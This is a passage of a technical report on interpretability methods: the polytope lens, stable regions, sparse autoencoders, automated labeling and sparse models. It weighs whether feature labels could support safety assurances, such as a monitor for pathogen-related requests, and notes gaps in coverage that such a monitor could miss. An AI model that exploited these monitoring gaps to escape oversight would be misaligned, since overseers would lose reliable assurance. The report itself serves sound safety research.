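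The models also tended to store features at right angles if they always appeared together, and in opposite directions if they never did. If large models do the same, a unit's worst interference will come from subjects that rarely appear with its own. A tester who samples ordinary texts at random would then seldom see the combinations that make the unit fail.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small model can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, using the absolute value function as their example. They suggested that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. They thought it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to the toy model. Real features differ in importance and frequency, and researchers don't start with a list of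 them.

### A direction whose meaning depends on size

Black, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture doubted, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), that finding the right directions would be enough to explain polysemantic neurons, as it would be if superposition were their whole cause. A ReLU removes interference only while the interference stays below a threshold, and multiplying all the activations by a constant can push it above. Doubling one layer's activations would not change the top class in a purely linear network, but such scaling does change it in InceptionV1. When the team scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Because a cheetah is also a big cat, the team took this as a sign that describing features as directions is partly right.

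The effect already appears in a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The first neuron is active on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second on one side of the line x₁ = x₂. The lines divide the plane into four regions. Within a region neither neuron switches on or off, so the whole network computes a single affine function, a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each region is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, although these four extend forever in some directions. A region's *spline code* records the state of each neuron, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

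| Spline code (h₁, h₂) | Region | Hidden vector | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | (0, x₁ − x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂) | 2x₁ − 1 |

The input (0.4, 0.2) has code 01. Its hidden vector is (0, 0.2), which points along the second neuron's axis. Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.4) keeps its direction the same but moves it across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 into the region with code 11. The hidden vector becomes (0.2, 0.4), which points about 27 degrees away from the old one, and the output triples from 0.2 to 0.6. A researcher who had labeled the hidden direction (0, 1) would find that a stronger version of the same input no longer produces that direction. This happens because of the bias of −1. Without it, both lines would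 pass through the origin, and scaling an input could not move it across either line.

The triangle of three features has polytopes too. Its three output ReLUs divide the hidden plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. In three wedges only one output is active, and in the other three, two are. The input (1, 0.4, 0) lands in the wedge for feature 1 alone, which is why the second feature disappears. Since all the biases are zero, a point's direction is enough to determine its wedge, so a description in terms of directions and one in terms of regions agree. They can disagree once training moves the biases away from zero. (Elhage and colleagues also use the word "polytope", but for the shape that the feature directions form, such as the triangle itself.)

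In a deeper network, each new layer cuts the existing regions into smaller ones. Its boundaries bend where they meet those of an earlier layer, because the function that feeds into it changes there. A spline code for several layers lists the states of all their neurons in order. The code identifies a region in the input space of the first of those layers and shows which neurons were active as the activations passed through the later ones.

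### A feature as a group of polytopes

The *Hamming distance* between two codes is the number of places in which they differ. Polytopes that share a side have codes at a Hamming distance of 1, because a single neuron switches at the boundary between them. In the two-neuron network, codes 01 and 11 differ only in the first neuron. Their outputs, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ − 1, differ by x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is what the first neuron contributes. This difference is zero on the boundary and grows as the input moves away from it. Codes 00 and 11 are at a Hamming distance of 2, and their regions touch only at the point (0.5, 0.5).

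Black and colleagues reasoned that polytopes with similar codes should apply similar functions on average, unless some neurons have unusually large weights. A network can then treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby polytopes. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that apply similar functions. In this report's terms, the group is the unit that carries the feature. A developer would describe its pathogen unit by a rule for which codes belong to the group, instead of by a direction and a threshold.

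The team intended polytopes to supplement directions with an account of where a direction stops meaning what its label says. Directions remain useful because the network is affine inside a single polytope, so they work there as they would in a linear network, and points in neighbouring polytopes usually lie in similar directions. Without such an account, an auditor who has checked a direction at ordinary activation sizes has no principled way to tell at what size the label fails.

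### What the experiments found

Black and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

They first predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several regions, each with a single meaning. To find such regions, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. Most clusters had one recognisable theme. Some in InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 contained strings of DNA or descriptions of a specific emotional state. Next, they discarded the sizes of the activations and clustered GPT-2's spline codes by Hamming distance. These clusters also made sense. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer contained decimal points in numbers. Each entry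 in a code is a zero or one that records which side of a boundary the activations are on, and many entries together confine the activations to a small region.

These results do not favour polytopes over directions. Networks compute fairly smooth functions, so nearby activations should usually have similar meanings under either account. The paper gives the same reason for expecting the clusters. A better test would be to take a single polysemantic direction and check whether its meanings lie in separate regions.

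They did run a related experiment, and its results largely favoured directions. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of the smallest GPT-2 model with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each set of activations as a sum of fixed patterns in positive amounts. They then checked which clusters contained the examples closest to each direction. Most of the directions appeared to have a single meaning, although on a strong version of their theory even these should cross many boundaries and change meaning along the way. The team also found directions of this kind in InceptionV1. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes in a layer.

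The team's prediction about boundaries did better. If a network uses its ReLUs to tell classes apart, it should place more boundaries between a dog and a bus than between two dogs. Activations for different classes also lie further apart, so comparing raw counts of boundaries would be unfair. The researchers therefore divided the Hamming distance between two images' spline codes by the ordinary distance between their activations, which gives the number of boundaries per unit of distance.

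In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output. This fits the theory, since two photographs of dogs may share few lines and curves but will both contain fur and a snout, which only later layers represent. In an untrained copy of the network, the density was not lower within classes.

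The untrained copy is not a fully convincing control. In another experiment, the team noticed that its activations converged on the same output for different images, perhaps because of a quirk in their version of InceptionV1. A network that nearly erases the differences between images might show no difference between classes for that reason alone. The effect also grows through the layers of the trained network, which is better evidence because it does not depend on the control.

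The third prediction was that, as an activation vector is scaled up or down, the predicted class should change where the vector crosses many boundaries in a short distance. The researchers scaled activations in an early layer of InceptionV1 and tracked the class scores and the density of boundaries. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin in every direction they tried, including random ones, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. The untrained network had no such shell. When they scaled activations up, the vector crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed in many places.

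The team considered the prediction only partly supported, because boundaries seemed to mark the smallest size at which a direction keeps its meaning but not the largest. This may be because a large activation can move far enough under a single affine function to change the class without crossing a boundary. Knowing the smallest size is less useful to an auditor than knowing the largest. In the cougar example, making activations larger caused the failure, and an auditor could not have predicted it from the density of boundaries.

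### The case against polytopes

Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, because they follow from the arithmetic of the ReLU. Their existence therefore cannot show that they are the right unit for interpreting a trained network. To support that claim, the theory has to predict something that training changes. The paper's best answers to this objection are the shell around the origin and the difference in density between classes, though that difference is small.

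The view that features are directions is compatible with networks being non-linear. On this view, directions usually have meanings before and after a ReLU layer, and the circuit describes how the layer turns the first set into the second. The work on induction heads and curve detectors took this approach without mentioning regions. Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a roughly standard size before each layer uses it. This should make it harder for a model to encode meaning in the size of an activation, because the scaling factor depends on everything else in the stream. However, the neurons inside each layer still switch on and off, so normalisation weakens the case for polytopes without removing it.

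The number of polytopes creates a practical problem. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ possible codes, although many of them correspond to no region. For example, a layer of 100 neurons with two inputs has about 10³⁰ possible codes but at most 5,051 regions, because that is the most pieces into which 100 lines can cut a plane. A larger share of the codes can occur as the number of inputs grows, and with 100 inputs all of them can. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which the number of regions in trained networks grew as the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the input dimension, which is often above 1,000 for image classifiers. According to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), the number of regions can grow exponentially in both the input dimension and the number of layers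 when every hidden layer is wider than the input.

Black and colleagues answered that nobody needs to list the polytopes. Anyone can find an input's code by running the network on it, and there are far fewer clusters of codes than codes. This works for exploring a network, but for assurance it has the same weakness as a list of examples. The clusters come from a sample of inputs, so any region the sample missed would belong to no cluster.

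The most serious objection, which the paper raises, is that polytopes do not provide separable parts. Suppose that ten features can each be present or absent in a text independently. A description in terms of directions needs ten units, and someone who understands those ten can work out what any combination means. Clustering puts each text into exactly one group, so it might need 1,024 groups, one per combination, and learning what 500 of them mean would not explain the rest. The pathogen unit would become a long list of regions for pathogen texts in English, in Finnish, phrased as questions, and so on, each needing its own check.

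"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" countered that even with a perfect list of feature directions, each combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference, and therefore its own pattern of active and inactive neurons. One generally has to run the calculation to know which neurons a new combination will activate. In that sense the combinations behave like separate cases, and a list of directions only hides this. The paper expressed hope that the patterns would have some structure, and suggested looking for directions in the space of spline codes as a way to break them into parts. It left open whether the benefits of this approach outweighed its drawbacks.

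### Regions since 2022

Later researchers have found regions in language models, but much larger ones than single polytopes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They recorded the residual stream after the first layer for each prompt, A and B, and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they let the rest of the model run and measured how far its final activations had moved from where they started:

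d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F stands for the rest of the model and α runs from 0 to 1. For this pair the curve stayed almost flat, jumped, and then stayed almost flat again, as if the activations had crossed a single border between two stable regions. For a pair with similar endings ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), d rose almost in a straight line. The researchers took this to mean that both activations lay in one region.

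Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights showed nearly straight lines. Models therefore learn stable regions, as Black and colleagues would have hoped. The team also counted how many neuron gates in the last layer of one small model switched between the two ends of the path. One jump typically involved hundreds or thousands of switches, so each stable region must contain a vast number of polytopes. That model uses smooth gates, so its polytopes are only approximate, but the result suggests that most boundaries make little difference by themselves.

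Janiak and colleagues think that the borders follow differences in meaning, but in their data the borders could simply follow differences in the last token. Pairs that produced no sharp jump consistently ended in the same token, and pairs that produced a very sharp one ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the activations at the last position may carry little information beyond that token. The jump was smoother but still present when the team intervened after the seventh layer. They saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Google's Gemma.

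In earlier work on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Sattelberg and colleagues found that they could merge linear regions into clusters and keep much of the accuracy. Counting regions therefore overstates how complicated a network is. The result supports treating a feature as a group of polytopes, but it does not show which groups to form or how to label them.

Spline codes omit how strongly each neuron fires. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) measured what this loses in one case, using eight neurons in layer 11 of a transformer to predict the 25% of tokens on which the layer's non-linearity matters most. A simple classifier was right 79.2% of the time when given only which neurons were on, and 78.8% when given their exact activations. If the test kept the natural proportions, always answering "no" would score 75%, so neither version predicted very much. The exact activations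 did help to predict how strong the non-linear effect would be.

The idea of regions with directions inside them has had more success than polytopes themselves. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, split the activation space of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions. They fitted these regions statistically to 100 million activations and did not use the boundaries where neurons switch. Each region has a centre μ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W, so an activation inside it is approximately

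x ≈ μ + Wz

where the ten numbers in z give its position relative to the centre. For example, a region in Llama covered film genres, and its internal directions separated fantasy from television series and from detective stories. This gives each region some separable parts, which clusters of spline codes lacked.

A single region often captured only part of a concept. The team used another language model to judge 670 regions, and 61% had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Black and colleagues had expected this pattern when they described a feature as a group of nearby regions, though they had much smaller regions in mind.

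Shafran and colleagues also tested whether their units affect what a model does. In one test, an intervention had to change only the model's representation of a city's continent. Their method scored 85.7 on Gemma, against 71.7 for sparse autoencoders, whose directions apply everywhere. Using only the centres worked about as well as the full method for a city's continent, country and language, but cut the score from 80 to 39 for a variable that tracks positions in multiple-choice questions. Some information depends on which region an activation is in, and some on directions inside the region. A developer who described a unit by only one of the two could miss information the model uses.

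Weighted by size, 96% of the decompositions were judged interpretable, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less reliable because the criteria differed. Students judged whether a position inside a region grouped an activation with related ones, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of autoencoder features fit the context.

Neurons may have been a better unit than both groups assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. This result doesn't refute superposition, because a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons, but it means researchers may be able to find the parts that matter for one behaviour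 before settling which unit is correct in general.

Polytopes in the strict sense have remained most useful to mathematicians and to engineers who work with small networks. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) treats a deep network as an affine spline, a function made of flat pieces over a tiling of its input space. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the codes of single layers to study what networks represent. Codes also support exact proofs about ReLU networks, because the network is an affine function within each polytope.

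Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use polytopes to explain the decisions of networks that control machines. Suppose that the two-neuron network above controls a brake and applies it when y exceeds 0.5. For the input (0.8, 0.4), with code 11 and y = 0.6, their method would collect the conditions that define the polytope and add the one that produces the decision:

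x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and x₁ > 0.75

The method then removes any condition that the others already imply, and the remaining conditions are the explanation. The explanation is exact, because every input that satisfies these conditions makes the network brake. To explain why the network did not make a different decision, the method searches outwards through neighbouring polytopes, changing one entry of the code at a time, until it finds one where the network makes that decision. It examines only the polytopes it needs, because Woods and colleagues consider it infeasible in general to enumerate them all, even for small networks.

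If x₁ and x₂ were a vehicle's speed and its closeness to an obstacle, an engineer could compare the conditions with a safety rule. For a layer of a language model, the same method would return conditions on thousands of residual-stream numbers, and someone would still have to work out what those numbers mean.

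## Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels, 2023 to 2026

If a layer stores its features in directions that outnumber its neurons, researchers have to find those directions before they can label them. In 2023 several groups began to search for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It learns a *dictionary* of thousands or millions of directions. For any given token, a weighted sum of a few of these directions should approximate the model's activations.

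Researchers usually call the entries of the dictionary features. The term *dictionary feature* keeps an entry apart from the property it may carry.

### Encoding one vector

Let x be a layer's activations on one token, a list of D numbers. The encoder turns x into F numbers, where F is the size of the dictionary and usually much larger than D:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each number fᵢ is the activation of one dictionary feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions dᵢ in those amounts:

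x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. Because there are more directions than dimensions, many different sums of directions can produce the same vector. The second term, the sparsity penalty, favours sums that use few directions in small amounts, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, the network could avoid the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long.

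Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers per token and the dictionary has three entries, each of length 1. The encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, with a bias of −0.2 for each, and b_dec is zero. For x = (−2, −2.5), the encoder computes:

| Entry | Direction dᵢ | dᵢ · x | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2.5 | −2.7 | 0 |
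| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The decoder returns 3 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4). One dictionary feature now represents two numbers, with a squared error of 0.05. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 1.2 and the total loss is 1.25.

Without the bias, the third activation would be 3.2 and the squared error 0.01, but the penalty would rise to 1.28 and the total to 1.29. Training minimizes the total, so it produces the less accurate answer. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the surviving activations systematically too small. Some newer dictionaries avoid it by limiting how many entries fire rather than how strongly they fire. The TopK variant, for instance, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

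A *transcoder* has the same form but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer, h′, and has to produce that layer's output:

W_dec φ(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h′)

where φ is ReLU or one of its variants. A sparse autoencoder shows what information is present at one point in the model. A transcoder stands in for a step of the calculation, so researchers can trace a circuit from one dictionary feature to the next without going through polysemantic neurons. Its task is harder because it has to imitate a calculation instead of copying a vector. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that transcoders for GPT-2 generally strayed further from their targets than sparse autoencoders did.

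### Thousands of units from 512 neurons

The most detailed early study was *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. They trained about the smallest language model that could show the problem, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They then collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on them, but mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096.

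One entry fired on Arabic script, a label the team could test properly because a program can recognise Arabic characters. These characters make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fired. That share was 25% when the entry was barely active and 98% when it was highly active. Setting the entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was equivalent to the entry, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages.

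The entry also repeatedly failed to fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different entry fired. If the subject had been culturing pathogens instead of Arabic, a verifier who watched only the first entry would have missed the text where it failed to fire.

Arabic script is an unusually easy case, so one author also scored a sample of only 162 dictionary features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing at their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it responded to. The median dictionary feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

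To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the researchers ran the model with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. This raised the model's loss 21% as much as deleting the layer did, so they reported that the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

Larger dictionaries also divided subjects more finely. In a dictionary with 512 entries, one entry responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary with 4,096 entries, three did. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*. They suspected that there may be no single correct number of features, which would make it hard to say when a dictionary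 is complete.

### How a machine writes and scores a label

Nobody can inspect a million dictionary features by hand. The usual solution comes from an earlier project on neurons, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a few short texts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
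2. A simulator, also GPT-4, sees only the description and some new texts, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one with no relation to the truth scores about 0.

The score depends heavily on the texts used in the second step. Suppose a neuron fires on the names of rivers, and one of the texts reads "From the Thames to the Danube". The real activations are 9 on "Thames", 5 on "Danube" and 0 elsewhere. A simulator given the wrong label "London landmarks" predicts 10 on "Thames" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.85.

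OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average score of 0.15. Some of the low scores are probably due to polysemantic neurons, which no short description fits. Labels that people wrote for the same neurons also scored poorly.

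To check the score, the team overwrote a neuron's activations with the simulated ones to see whether the model's output changed. They found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute for this test, which takes more computation. They also considered whether GPT-4's descriptions might help another copy of GPT-4 but mean little to a person. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the team found that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

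Labels that are too broad are a more persistent problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop". The label "stop" can still score well, because the strongly activating texts all contain the full phrase and random texts seldom contain the word. Cheaper tests have since replaced the simulator in many projects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced several, including one in which a judge reads whole texts and decides which should activate the unit. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million dictionary features for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

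*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the OpenAI procedure to compare dictionaries with other ways of choosing directions, mainly in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the early layers, dictionary features scored far higher than neurons, random directions or directions found by standard statistical methods. By layer 4, one of those methods did about as well, and in the final layer dictionary features had almost no advantage.

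They also published the labels of the first five entries in one dictionary. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the label was misleading. These five are a more informative sample than hand-picked examples would be, because the order of the entries was arbitrary.

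They also ran a test that did not rely on labels. The model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. The researchers ran the same sentence with Vanessa instead of Bob, copied the values of dictionary features from that run into the original one, and counted how many features they had to copy before the model predicted "Vanessa". They needed fewer dictionary features than principal components, a standard way of choosing directions, which suggests that the dictionary had separated out some of the information the model uses.

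### Dictionaries for production models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

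The best-known entry fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the researchers held the entry at ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the bridge.

Another entry gives better evidence because the team tested its label against other explanations. The entry fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. Raising its value made the model output an error message for correct code. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

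Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well texts matched the labels of selected entries. Texts that strongly activated an entry matched its label well, but weaker activations were less specific. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give a false sense of security, because that entry usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* addresses this concern by arguing that the strongest activations affect the model most. That argument is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but a monitor needs an activation threshold, and the label may be wrong for much of the range above it.

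The researchers had more trouble testing whether an entry fires on every text that matches its label. They checked a few translations for the bridge and left the rest to future work. They also thought it likely that their dictionaries were missing most of the model's features, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rarer a concept was in the training data, the larger the dictionary had to be to include an entry for it. Detailed text about culturing pathogens is rare, so a dictionary may lack an entry for it even though it matters for safety.

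*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's application of the method to GPT-4 at about the same time, using the TopK variant and a dictionary of 16 million entries. When GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from this dictionary, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so a verifier who studies the rebuilt version is studying a noticeably weaker model.

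### Do the same units come back?

If a dictionary lists parts that a model really has, training the dictionary again should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries on the same activations and changing only the random initialization. For dictionaries with 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries appeared in both runs. Dictionaries that used the older ReLU and sparsity penalty were more consistent between runs than those that used TopK.

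The older variant had looked fairly stable in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer transformer from different random starts, trained a dictionary for each, and matched every entry with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They suggested that some entries lacked a good match because the two dictionaries split the same subject differently. If so, the instability would be less worrying for research, but a label such as "digits in base64" would still hold for only one way of splitting. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

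A second test checks whether the labels reflect what the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the automatic labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

Bricken and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar control, in which they shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on its activations. Many of the entries fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. The two results may be compatible, because an entry that fires only on the word "file" is easy to label and predict, so it gets a high automatic score even though a person reading it can see that it is trivial.

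Bricken and colleagues also pointed out that a dictionary learns only from activations, not from how the rest of the model uses them. If an entry that fires on Arabic also makes Arabic output more likely, the match between the two must come from the model. This is a good defence of the entries researchers have tested this way, but not of labels supported only by a high average score, which is often all a developer could offer for millions of them.

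### Simple baselines and Google DeepMind's decision

By 2025 researchers were asking whether dictionaries could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. The main alternative was the linear probe, a single direction fitted to examples that people have labelled. A probe takes very little compute to train, but it finds only what its designers decide to look for.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets. It focused on conditions in which the features ought to help, such as few examples, mislabelled examples, or test data that differed from the training data. The features performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

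Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained a similar result on a safety task and made SAE research a lower priority. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that it had not seen in training. No single dictionary feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on activations rebuilt from the dictionary also did worse than one on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

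The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being, but it still expected them to help with exploring a model. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.

Dictionaries have also had limited success in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. For example, asking a model to talk about a bridge is usually more effective than adjusting a direction in its activations.

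Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are less effective for acting on known concepts but valuable for discovering unknown ones. Templeton and colleagues describe a case that supports this. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first probed for whether each piece was black or white, but the model turned out to record whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent.

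Templeton and colleagues claimed that dictionary learning would not have started from that mistaken assumption. But the method can still miss most features. They also cite a report by Robert Aizi (2024), whose title states that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model.

The discovery argument is persuasive for research, and some auditors also have reason to search without knowing in advance which concepts to look for. It helps less with the hypothetical pathogen claim, because a regulator already knows the concept. On the evidence so far, a developer who wants to detect such requests would do better to start with a linear probe, and a verifier could reasonably ask how the dictionary feature compares with one.

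### The part that reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary leaves an error, x − x̂, which has no label. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared how GPT-2's predictions changed when its activations were replaced with the rebuilt ones or with random points equally far from the originals. The rebuilt activations changed the predictions roughly two to four times as much, which suggests that the error is not random noise that researchers could mostly ignore.

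Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later argued that the random points had been too easy a comparison, because most random directions have little effect on a model. When they chose directions that more closely resembled real activations, the gap was no longer unusually large. The dictionaries still do damage, but this result removes the suggestion that they damage something special.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the error from the original activations with a simple linear formula. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same texts as smaller ones. Adding entries may therefore do little to reduce the error on the texts where a dictionary is least reliable.

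For a verifier this is a problem of coverage, because the model could also carry information about pathogens in the unlabelled remainder.

### Models built to be easier to read

Researchers could avoid the search for directions by training models whose neurons each had a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues had tried this by limiting the model to very few active neurons at once, but it failed for a reason they illustrated with a tiny model. In this model, four equally common features, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training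 favors a neuron with two meanings even though there is no superposition.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, limited the connections instead of the activity. They trained small language models in which nearly all weights were exactly zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple programming tasks, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

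One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit started with two neurons in the first MLP layer, one that responded to any quotation mark and one that distinguished single marks from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and removing the circuit made the model fail at the task.

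This avoids two weaknesses of dictionaries, since the circuit consists of the model's own parts and there is no reconstruction error. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team also reported early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which would bring back the question of whether the readable model matches the one in use.

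Arora and colleagues' results on ordinary neurons suggest that, for certain behaviours, a developer could make its claim about part of the model itself, without training a special model.

### What a label is worth to someone who did not write it

Templeton and colleagues wrote that later work might, for example, support the claim that suppressing or activating certain features provides high assurance that Claude will not help anyone make weapons of mass destruction. This closely resembles the hypothetical claim about the pathogen unit. A verifier would receive a direction, a label and a score, all from the party that wants the claim accepted.

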